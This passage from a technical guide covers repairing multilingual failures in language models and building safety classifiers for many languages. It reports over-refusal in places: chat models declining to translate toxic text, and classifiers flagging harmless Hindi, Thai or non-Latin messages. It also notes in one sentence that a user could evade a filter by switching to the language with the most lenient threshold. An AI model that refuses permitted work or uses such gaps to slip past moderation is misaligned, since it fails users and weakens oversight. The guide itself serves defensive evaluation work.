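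For each language, the researchers then switched off 100 neurons that contributed strongly to the wrong token in the original model and much less in the multilingual version. The share of lines in the right language rose from 24.0% to 89.4% in Chinese and from 33.4% to 85.5% in Arabic. It reached only 50.0% in Japanese and 40.3% in Korean, where the multilingual version scored 95.8% and 100%. Nie and colleagues describe the two methods as on par for most languages, which somewhat overstates the results. The side effects were small, with a loss of 1.5 points on a test of drawing inferences from sentences. The researchers chose the neurons for each language using prompts in that language, so the experiment doesn't test whether a fix in one language carries over to others.

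### Token-level optimisation

DPO changes the probability of a whole answer, although only one word of it may be in the wrong language. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, describe a Samsung method, token-level policy optimisation, that trains only on the point of the error:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a program looks for the first token in a wrong language. If there is none, the answer is not used.
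2. The program lists the 16 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point.
3. It continues the text for three more tokens after each candidate and checks whether the result is in the right language.
4. Training makes the good candidates more likely and the bad ones less likely.

The size of each push depends on the candidate's original probability, *p*:

$$
A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i - \mu)}{Z}
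$$

*R* is the reward, for example 1 for a token in the right language and 0 for one in a wrong language. μ is the average reward, weighted by probability, and *Z* scales the pushes so that their sizes add up to 1. If a model writing Korean gives a Ukrainian token a 50% chance and two Korean tokens 30% and 20%, the average reward is 0.5 and the pushes are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two Korean tokens keep their 3-to-2 ratio, which helps preserve what the model had learned about choosing between them.

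Choo and colleagues trained four small models separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On average, the share of replies free of language confusion rose from 96.7% to 99.2%, and accuracy on a set of general tests fell from 58.4% to 58.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced confusion equally well but cut accuracy to 50.7%, and DPO cut it to 55.9%. Llama 3.1 8B had a large loss in one case that the averages don't show.

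| Language | Replies free of confusion, before and after TLPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TLPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 99.7% → 99.8% | 57.9% | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Arabic | 93.5% → 99.5% | 56.1% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Korean | 91.0% → 99.0% | 55.6% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| Japanese | 99.6% → 99.5% | 55.8% | 56.0% | 56.1% |

Accuracy on maths problems that called for a solution in Arabic fell from 74.9% to 65.2%. This model's average accuracy across the four languages was the same after TLPO as after DPO, so TLPO's advantage comes from the other three models.

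English also counts as acceptable in these scores, because people often mix English terms into other languages. A reply to a Korean user entirely in English would pass. When Choo and colleagues counted English as an error, only 63.3% of replies passed before training and 77.6% after TLPO, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. TLPO therefore only partly fixes unwanted English, the most common kind of confusion. The researchers tested each model only in English and the language they had trained it on, so it is unknown whether training on Korean errors would help in Japanese.

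Another option is to filter tokens as the model writes, without changing its weights. This goes further than naming the reply language in a product's instructions. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) describes a small added component that predicts which groups of tokens are allowed at each step and blocks the rest. It reports that this cut language confusion by an order of magnitude. The component treats Latin script as one group, so it presumably can't stop a model from switching to English in the middle of a French reply.

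### Why a model misses a fact it knows

Missing facts can have a similar cause. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tracked how OLMo 2 7B, a model trained mostly on English, ranked possible answers at each layer. For one question in Spanish, "London" ranked high in the later layers while "Londres" stayed low, so the model had the fact but couldn't put it into Spanish.

In languages written in other scripts, such as Chinese, the model more often answered in the right language but got the fact wrong. The researchers attribute this to these languages being too weakly connected to the part of the model that retrieves facts. In every language, though, the most common failure was an incoherent answer.

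To repair this, they built PolyFact, a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions, each in the same 12 languages, from the public database Wikidata. They used it to compare four methods:

- Fine-tuning teaches the correct answer in each language separately.
- DCO trains the model to spread probability over the answer options in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align, the method described earlier that picks a reference from many English answers, trains the other languages to agree with it.
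- A version of GRPO, a method that rewards a model's own attempts, gives a point for each language answered correctly, takes off half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and adds a bonus point if all 12 are right.

In a separate test of factual recall, the models wrote answers without being given options, in seven languages used in training and ten that were not. The table shows accuracy before training and the change in percentage points afterward. Qwen2.5's earlier training included much more multilingual text than OLMo 2's.

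| Method | OLMo 2, trained | OLMo 2, held-out | Qwen2.5, trained | Qwen2.5, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 13.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Fine-tuning produced the largest gains on PolyFact's own multiple-choice questions but little improvement here, so a team that tested only in the format of its training data would have picked the wrong method. CM-Align suited the model with strong English, and GRPO suited the multilingual one.

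The best methods carried over well to held-out languages. With GRPO, OLMo 2's accuracy rose by 12.6 points in Catalan, 11.5 in Dutch and 10.7 in Vietnamese, though it fell by 2.1 in Greek. Most of GRPO's gain came from fewer incoherent answers, so the gain is weaker evidence of better access to facts than its size suggests. No run used English data alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a team could get without the other 11 languages.

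Accuracy on the written answers fell when von Rad and colleagues first trained the models on more text in the target languages, using 235 million tokens of parallel translations. It dropped by 5.0 to 7.5 points in OLMo 2 and by 8.8 to 12.0 points in Qwen2.5.

### Wrong-language names

GRPO training rewarded only answers in the target language, but it introduced nearly as many cases as it fixed where the model gave the right answer in English instead. The new errors were concentrated in questions whose answers are proper nouns, such as the maker of a product. These questions made up 55% of the test, but 61% of the questions that OLMo 2 newly got wrong in Russian, 73% in Spanish and 76% in French.

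Von Rad and colleagues blame the training data. Wikidata often lists the English name of a company or person under other languages too, so the reference answer in Spanish may be an English name. In their explanation, rewarding those answers trained the model to prefer English names, but they did not retrain with local names to confirm this. A team can check its own reference answers with little effort by having a native speaker read the names before training.

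### Correcting a single fact

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model, such as who holds an office, by altering a few weights directly. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) defines an edit made in one language as successful in another if the model gives the new answer in that second language and its answers to unrelated questions don't change.

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Llama 3.1 8B using English only. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. With AlphaEdit, the most effective method on one set of facts, the success rate was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. The last three figures may overstate the edit's effect, because a model that had learned neither answer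 would still give the new one a higher probability some of the time.

Such methods treat a layer as a lookup table. The internal state that a question produces acts as a key, and the edit changes what the layer returns for that key. An English edit can fail in Hindi because the Hindi question produces a different key. With ROME, an earlier method, at most about 40% of the edit's effect reached the German question, and less than 8% reached the Hindi and Urdu questions.

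An edit can also fail because the Hindi question needs a different change. Verma and colleagues split the remaining error, *g*, into these two parts:

$$
\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}
$$

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the change the edit makes for the English question, and α is the share of it that reaches the Hindi one. The change the Hindi question needs has one part in the same direction as *r*<sub>1</sub>, of relative size γ, and a perpendicular part, *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>⊥</sup>. In an invented case with γ = 0.3, α = 0.05 and a perpendicular part 0.9 times as long as *r*<sub>1</sub>, the error is 0.06 + 0.81 = 0.87. Making α equal to γ would remove only the 0.06. The perpendicular part was also the main obstacle in the real models, so a stronger English edit would not solve the problem.

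Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, tested both directions with 1,010 facts, many of them about Chinese history and literature. These are the accuracy figures for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits with a method called MEMIT:

| Language of the edit | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 44.4% is probably about what the model would score in Chinese without any editing, rather than a sign of partial transfer from English. With another editing method, PMET, the model scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited, which suggests that these are close to its unedited scores. Even wrong answers can earn some credit, because the scoring counts partial matches. If the unedited scores are this high, almost nothing transferred in either direction.

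Editing a fact in both languages worked in both for Llama 3 and Qwen2 7B, but not for Mistral 7B, where Chinese edits failed even on their own. However, *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that facts edited in one language with its method, LangEdit, can spread to others. Until more tests confirm this, a team should correct a fact in every language it serves and check each one.

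### Reasoning in the user's language

A model can often avoid weak reasoning in Telugu by reasoning in English and translating the result. But a Telugu speaker who doesn't read English then can't check the steps. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) examines how to train models to reason at length in nine languages other than English.

They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 worked solutions in English. They fine-tuned other copies on 1,000 solutions each, which Gemini 2.0 Flash had translated from English into a single target language. A correct answer counted only if the reasoning was entirely in the language of the question. On 500 maths problems, accuracy in languages other than English averaged 62.6% for the copy trained on English solutions and 78.3% for the copies trained on translated ones. The table gives results on a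 test of general knowledge and reasoning, including those for a copy trained on only 1,000 English solutions.

| Language | 1,000 English | 20,000 English | 1,000 translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 31.0% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| Thai | 29.3% | 52.9% | 49.1% |
| Marathi | 14.6% | 31.5% | 40.0% |
| Telugu | 12.8% | 15.5% | 34.0% |
| Swahili | 8.2% | 13.9% | 26.5% |

The large English set was still better for French and Thai on this test, and for Japanese in general. With equal amounts of data, translated solutions worked better than English ones in all five languages shown. Enough English data can therefore substitute for French data, but 20,000 English solutions helped little in Telugu or Swahili.

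Part of the benefit came from keeping the model in the right language. On a set of competition maths problems, the copy trained on 20,000 English solutions stayed in Telugu 69% of the time, while the Telugu-trained copy always did. This can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because the English-trained copy solved only 3.3% of the problems and the Telugu-trained copy solved 15.3%. Even if all of the English-trained copy's correct answers were in Telugu, they would make up less than 5% of its Telugu replies.

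The result is less certain for other models. When Barua and colleagues repeated the equal-data comparison with Olmo 3 7B, translated data raised average maths accuracy by 16.5 points but average general accuracy by only 1.2. General accuracy fell in Marathi and Telugu.

English training also made the model more efficient in English, where it reached high accuracy with relatively short solutions. This gain did not transfer to other languages, where the same copy used more tokens and was less accurate. Training on translated solutions narrowed the gap. When the researchers measured length in bytes instead of tokens, the link between longer solutions and lower accuracy became weak, so much of the gap reflects how tokenizers split text.

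Specialised training can make a model worse at reasoning in some languages. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on maths in English and Chinese, scored 2 points higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5 in English after identical fine-tuning. But it scored 36 points lower when it had to reason in Chinese and 46 points lower in French, partly because it often switched to English midway.

### Whether the target language was needed

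| Failure | Was data in the target language needed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-language replies | Some non-English data was; the target language itself may not be | English-only tuning made same-language replies worse, but prompt examples in other languages fixed them |
| Poor recall of facts | Not for most languages tested | Training in 12 languages also helped most of ten held-out ones |
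| One incorrect fact | Yes, except perhaps in languages close to English | English edits reached German far better than Hindi, Urdu or Chinese |
| Weak reasoning | Yes for low-resource languages; less so for French and Japanese | 1,000 translated solutions beat 20,000 English ones in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili |

The differences may arise because each repair changes something different. Better recall mostly requires a general skill, such as translating a stored answer into the user's language, which a model can learn from several languages and apply in another. An edit changes one association, which the model seems to store separately for distant languages. Long reasoning in Telugu requires generating thousands of tokens of fluent Telugu, which a model doesn't learn from English examples.

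Fixing one of these failures is weak evidence that the others have improved. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) compared how well tasks transferred between languages with how often models replied in the wrong language, and found no consistent link across tasks or models. A team that improves factual recall or reasoning should therefore check separately that the model still replies in the right language. The same check should follow safety training, because it made a small Llama model stop answering in Slovak.

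## Building a safety classifier for many languages

Fine-tuning rarely removes every harmful answer, but a safety classifier can catch some of those that remain. A team can also retrain or replace the classifier without changing the model. To cover many languages, the team can translate each message into English and classify the translation, train one classifier on several languages, or train a separate classifier for one language or region.

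Comparisons of these designs rely on a few standard measures. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, given here from 0 to 100:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}
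$$

If a test contains only harmful messages, every flag is correct, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1. Several of the tests below have this weakness.

### Translating first

Translation lets a team use English classifiers, which have the most training data. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, tests this approach in 17 languages on ten datasets of toxic and harmless text written and labelled by people. For each language, it compares the best pairing of a translation program and an English classifier with the best classifier that reads the original text.

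Translation beat classifiers trained on a different kind of text from the test in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat classifiers trained on the same kind of text in only three of seven. So a team that already has labelled local data will often do better to train on it. The 13 wins may slightly overstate translation's advantage, because the researchers picked the best pairing by its score on the test itself.

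Translation helped more in languages with plenty of text, where translation programs are also better, so it could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. Still, in six of seven low-resource languages, a small English classifier applied to translated text was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model, used as a judge.

Chat models can also refuse to translate toxic text. The English classifier then receives an apology instead of the message and may well label the message harmless. Fine-tuning Llama on translation examples reduced refusals in every language and improved detection in 11 of 17. A team using this design should treat a refused translation as a reason to review the message.

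Each message has to pass through two models, which adds delay and cost. The delay can be small. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) measured at most 56 milliseconds for a system with a translation step, in five widely spoken languages. Published costs can leave out translation. For example, *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), a study of question answering, used ready-made translations and did not count the time or expense of producing them.

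An outside translation service receives every message it translates, including private ones. A team can avoid this by running an open translation model such as NLLB on its own machines, but the version Meta tested has 3.3 billion parameters, several times as many as some of the classifiers described below.

### One classifier for many languages

A classifier trained mainly on English can fail badly in other languages, even if it is built on a multilingual model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that on the toxic-text test RTP-LX, NemoGuard had an F1 score of 95.4 in English and 21.1 in Arabic, and WildGuard had 93.9 and 17.3. PolyGuard, which had Arabic training data, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic.

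Classifiers that check an agent's actions can also be sensitive to language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that when only the user's request was translated, mid-sized open models tended to block more harmless actions, some small ones missed more attacks, and the strongest models barely changed.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three quarters are machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest are real conversations with chatbots. The classifier predicts whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

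They also built a test set, PolyGuardPrompts, by translating 1,725 English examples into the other 16 languages, for about 29,000 examples in all. On harmful requests, the version of PolyGuard with 7 billion weights had an F1 of 87.1, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. A much smaller version, with half a billion weights, still scored 83.8.

PolyGuard has an advantage on this test because much of its training data came from the same English dataset. Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of the 7-billion-weight version on each kind of data, and the results show how large that advantage can be. Two columns give average F1, and the last gives recall on harmful text from eight other datasets.

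| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Other multilingual tests | Recall on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |

The first two copies were 20 points apart on the translated test, PolyGuardPrompts, but did about equally well on the other multilingual tests, even though the copy trained on real conversations had less than a third as much training data. A team that relied on PolyGuardPrompts alone would have rejected that copy. Its higher recall in the last column is weaker evidence in its favor, because a classifier that flags more of everything would also score higher there.

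### What translated tests miss

Kumar and colleagues gave each translation the same label as its English original. To check this, they had three people rate each of 50 examples per language. Translations scored 81 out of 100 on average, ranging from 76 in Japanese to 85 in Hindi. The majority verdicts on the originals and the translations nearly always matched, though less often in Japanese, so the translations mostly kept the intent of the English.

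Even accurate translations can miss local harms, though. Raters often disagreed about what was harmful, even in English, so the labels are less certain than they appear from a single score. The 17 languages include no low-resource ones because Kumar and colleagues lacked good enough models to translate into them.

For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents and had language models write test messages in each of 13 language settings instead of using translations. In their measurements, PolyGuard's F1 was 89 on PolyGuardPrompts, 71 on the simplest of the new messages, and 34 on messages that hid a violation in a plausible professional request with local details.

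Translation can't account for the whole drop. Many of the rules come from AI regulation that PolyGuard wasn't trained to enforce, and the second group of messages was meant to be hard. A test that isolates the effect of translation would need native and translated messages of similar difficulty, labelled under the same rules.

### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. They started from XLM-R, an older multilingual model trained on text in 100 languages, and expected that training on Hindi, for example, would also help with Marathi:

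1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages.
2. For each language, they averaged XLM-R's internal states over all the prompts to get a single list of numbers.
3. A clustering program sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. One group contains most of the South Asian languages, for example.
4. They chose between one and three languages from each group: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.
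5. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned XLM-R to label them safe or unsafe.

Bansal and Mishra call all 13 languages high-resource, although Swahili has little text by most measures. They tested the classifier on machine translations of six English test sets in 11 held-out languages, so most of the 100 languages have no separate score. The table shows F1 for the larger version, which has 560 million weights. Only Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors contain both harmless and harmful requests.

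| Language | Average of six tests | Aegis 2.0 | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 82.6 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 82.4 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
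| Pashto | 83.7 | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |

Judging by average scores, transfer looks excellent. The languages held out of training average 84.8, less than 2 points below English. French and Italian, both held out, each score 86.1, slightly above German (85.7) and Spanish (85.6), which were in the training data.

Four of the six tests contain only harmful requests, so the averages hide some weaknesses. On Aegis 2.0, the classifier did about 7 points worse in Icelandic and Hausa than in English. On JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a classifier that flagged everything would score 66.7, and this one scored only 68.6 in Thai. Transfer was therefore weakest in Icelandic, Hausa and Thai, which also had the three lowest averages with the smaller version of CREST. Bansal and Mishra suggest that the classifier does worse in Icelandic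 because the language's complex word forms break into many tokens.

The evidence for choosing languages by group is mixed. In a separate experiment, a classifier trained on Hindi averaged 86.3 on six South Asian languages, and one trained on Chinese averaged 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the classifier trained on Chinese scored less than a point higher than the one trained on Hindi. Training on both languages gave the highest average in each group, but all of that gain came from the four tests without harmless requests. On the two tests that include harmless requests, scores fell in both groups, which suggests that the combined classifier flagged more requests whether or not they were harmful. Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random.

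Training a classifier on Hindi could work nearly as well as training it on the target language. The Hindi classifier scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese, and 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. Across the South Asian group, the Sindhi classifier did much worse than the Hindi one, scoring 78.0 to the Hindi classifier's 85.6. Krasnodębska and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their experiments, where Latvian refusals helped English less than English refusals helped Latvian.

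CREST did poorly on harms tied to a particular culture. On a set of harmful questions about local customs and sensitivities, the larger version had an F1 of 56.8. Because every question was harmful, it caught only about 40% of them. CREST's main advantage is its small size. Bansal and Mishra report that it runs more than ten times as fast as large classifiers, and a model this small could run on a phone without sending messages to a server.

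### When the script itself looks dangerous

An early version of the classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger because its training data included translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

To remove this shortcut, the developers paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise it. They then translated both halves of each pair into 46 languages, so that neither the script nor the vocabulary would reveal the label. Harmless examples in fine-tuning data serve the same purpose when a team trains a model to refuse harmful requests.

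Translation models sometimes returned a refusal in the target language instead of a translation, and one Swahili refusal entered the data as a harmless message. The developers added a filter that compares each translation with typical refusals in several languages. Another model checked whether translations of harmful requests kept the original intent, but in a trial it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

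The table shows the finished classifier's results on PolyGuardPrompts, for versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. Missed harm is the share of harmful requests the classifier did not flag.

| Language | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
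| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The developers call the fix partial because these false-alarm rates are well above the 4.3% that the smaller version had in English on other tests. On this test, the smaller version flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts, about the same share as in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. So the fix seems to have worked for those scripts, and a general tendency to flag non-Latin text can't explain the results in Hindi and Thai.

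The developers' own figures don't support their explanation that there were too few harmful training examples in Indian and Southeast Asian languages. Harmful requests make up 28.7% of the training data in Indian languages and 30.1% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 25.4% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Poor test translations are also an unlikely cause for Hindi, which received the highest translation score in Kumar and colleagues' check. The cause remains unknown, and a team using this classifier in Hindi should have a native speaker read a sample of the flagged messages.

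Ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because many of the harmless prompts in this test were written to resemble harmful ones. The results don't cover messages that mix languages, which the developers left out of the training data.

### Regional classifiers and the choice of design

Some teams build a classifier for one language or region. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes one for Polish and reports that multilingual classifiers had false-alarm rates of 16% to 17% on messages from Polish users. People labelled only the messages that at least one classifier had flagged, so the comparison can't show how many harmful messages each classifier missed. *IndicGuard* (2026), which covers Indian languages, reports a slightly lower F1 on culturally adapted prompts (85.1) than on generic ones (86.8).

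Some multilingual classifiers raise far fewer false alarms than others, so a regional classifier isn't the only way to reduce them. In the developer's own tests in six languages, the multilingual classifier in *Exstill* (2026) flagged 9.8% of harmless content, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for three other current classifiers.

| Design | Accuracy | Delay and cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify in English | Good where translation is good; can lose slang and local meaning | Two models for every message, but no new training data | Depends on who runs the translation |
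| One multilingual classifier | Good in most trained languages; uneven in others | One model, which can be small | Messages can stay with the company or on the device |
| One classifier per language or region | Often the best with enough local data | Cheap to run, but each language needs labelled data and upkeep | Same as for a multilingual classifier |

For most teams, a multilingual classifier is the sensible starting point. They can add a regional classifier where they have many users and enough labelled data, and reserve translation for languages where the multilingual classifier does badly and translation works well.

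### One threshold for two languages

Most classifiers produce a score, and the product flags any message that scores above a threshold. Some only write "safe" or "unsafe", but a team can turn the probability of the first word into a score, as *TWGuard* (2026) did with its classifier for Taiwan. The paper also found that, in practice, false alarms can seriously annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

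The same threshold can produce very different results in two languages if harmless messages tend to score higher in one of them. In this invented example, the classifier catches 90% of harmful messages in both languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful messages (0.5%) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged (90%) | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 8% |
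| Harmless messages flagged | 19,900 | 79,600 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 18% | 5% |

The classifier flags four times as many harmless messages from speakers of language B as from speakers of language A. Reviewers read about five flagged messages for each harmful one they find in language A, and about 19 in language B. Recall is the same in both languages, so reporting it alone would hide these differences.

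Raising the threshold in language B reduces false alarms but also misses more harmful messages. Suppose lowering the false-alarm rate to 2% also lowers recall to 70%. The classifier then flags 59,700 fewer harmless messages and misses 1,500 harmful ones instead of 500. This trade-off may be acceptable for mild insults but not for threats of violence. The choice of threshold also depends on whether a flag blocks the message or only sends it to a reviewer.

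To set a threshold for a language, a team can proceed as follows:

1. Native speakers label a random sample of real messages.
2. The team runs the classifier on the harmless ones and sorts them by score. For a false-alarm rate of 2%, it sets the threshold so that 2% of them score higher.
3. It measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of harmful messages.
4. It confirms both rates on messages that played no part in choosing the threshold.

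If recall is too low at every acceptable false-alarm rate, changing the threshold won't help, because it doesn't improve the classifier's ability to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. The team then needs more training data in that language or a different design.

HaloGuard's developers set a separate threshold for each of 75 labels, which combine a verdict with a type of content, but did not vary the thresholds by language. A separate threshold for each label in English and their 46 other languages would mean 3,525 thresholds, far more than most teams could calibrate. A team could start with one threshold per language and add separate ones only for the most serious harms.

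Using a different threshold for each language also requires a program that detects the language, and messages that mix languages, such as Tanglish, can confuse it. A malicious user could switch to the language with the most lenient threshold. Messages in an uncertain or mixed language should therefore get a cautious default threshold.

### Setting thresholds with few labelled messages

Small samples give unreliable thresholds. If a classifier flags 4 of 200 harmless messages, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. With 40 flags in 2,000 messages, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%.

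Harmful messages are harder to collect. At the rate in the example, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about ten, too few to measure recall. Labelling only the flagged messages would find more harmful ones, but none that the classifier missed. A team can instead label some unflagged messages, especially those scoring just below the threshold, and add translated harmful requests that a native speaker has checked. Recall on the translations is only a rough estimate of recall on messages written by local users.

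Unlabelled messages can also reveal false alarms. In the example, the classifier flags 2.4% of all messages in language A and 8.4% in language B. If the team has good reason to think harm is rare in both, most of the difference must come from false alarms. The team could temporarily raise the threshold in language B until the two rates are closer. If harm is actually more common in language B, this change would hide the difference.

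Another simple check is to translate a few hundred ordinary English messages and compare the translations' scores with the originals'. If nearly all the translations score higher, the classifier is probably reacting to the language or script. This test would have exposed HaloGuard's mistake about the weather. Borrowing a threshold from a related language is riskier, since none of these studies tested whether thresholds carry over between related languages.

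Until enough labels are available, a flag in language B could trigger a second check instead of a block. For example, the product could translate only the flagged messages and run them through an English classifier. This would take 84,100 translations instead of a million and could clear many false alarms, but it would not find the 500 harmful messages the first classifier missed.

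## Checking a fix in languages it was not trained on

A repair is complete when the failure has become rarer in every language the team meant to cover and nothing else has become noticeably worse. A team can check this in six steps:

1. Choose held-out languages, and write down how much improvement counts as success and how much damage is acceptable.
2. Give the same harmful and harmless requests to the model before and after the repair, several times each.
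3. Have native speakers check the judge's labels on answers from both versions.
4. Test the change in each language, allowing for the number of languages.
5. Compare over-refusal, comprehension, reply language, fluency and knowledge.
6. Repeat the check after any later training.

### Choosing the held-out languages

A fix that works only in close relatives of the training language will look universal if the team tests only those relatives. Picking one language from each family doesn't guarantee grammatical variety. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, compared the grammar of 2,467 languages and found that for 32% of them, the language with the most similar grammar belongs to a different family.

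Script matters too. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much training on one language helps a model learn another, for every pairing of 38 languages. Languages that shared a script helped each other more than those that didn't, and sharing a family also helped. Those results concern a model's initial training, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found no such reliable pattern for detoxification. Since nobody knows which property will matter for a given fix, the held-out languages should vary in all of them. For a fix made in English, a team might choose these:

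| Language | Relation to English | Script | Text available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Close | Latin | Much |
| Russian | Distant | Cyrillic | Much |
| Vietnamese | None | Latin | Much |
| Korean | None | Hangul | Much |
| Yoruba | None | Latin | Little |

Of these three properties, Vietnamese differs from Korean only in script and from Yoruba only in the amount of text. If the fix works in Vietnamese but fails in Yoruba, scarce text is the first explanation to check.

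A team with access to the weights can also measure how similarly the model represents each language and English. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* found that this measure was much better than linguistic similarity at predicting how well examples in a prompt transferred between languages. The team should test the fix in at least one language that the model represents very differently from English.

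A language is no longer held out once the team changes the fix in response to results in that language, so it helps to leave one or two languages untested until the final check.

### How many requests to use

To test whether a fix cut the unsafe-response rate from 10% to 5%, a team needs about 435 requests per version if it tests the old and new versions on different requests. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none.

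Giving both versions the same requests usually takes fewer, because neither version can get an easier set by luck. Only the requests whose verdict changes affect the comparison. If *d* is the share that change in either direction and δ is the fall in the unsafe-response rate, the number of requests needed is about:

$$
n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}
$$

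If the repair fixes 6% of requests and makes 1% newly unsafe, *d* is 0.07, δ is 0.05 and the team needs about 218 requests. If it fixes 5% and makes none newly unsafe, 155 are enough. If the two versions fail on unrelated requests, the team needs about 438, and pairing does not reduce the number.

The usual test for such data, McNemar's, compares the number of fixed requests with the number of newly unsafe ones and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split that uneven. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact version of the test misses real differences more often than a variant called mid-p, so a team using the exact version needs somewhat more requests to detect the same difference.

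Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would get through 300 requests without a failure about 5% of the time. In general, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of requests, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the use of this rule in drug trials that find no cases of a side effect.

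### Asking more than once

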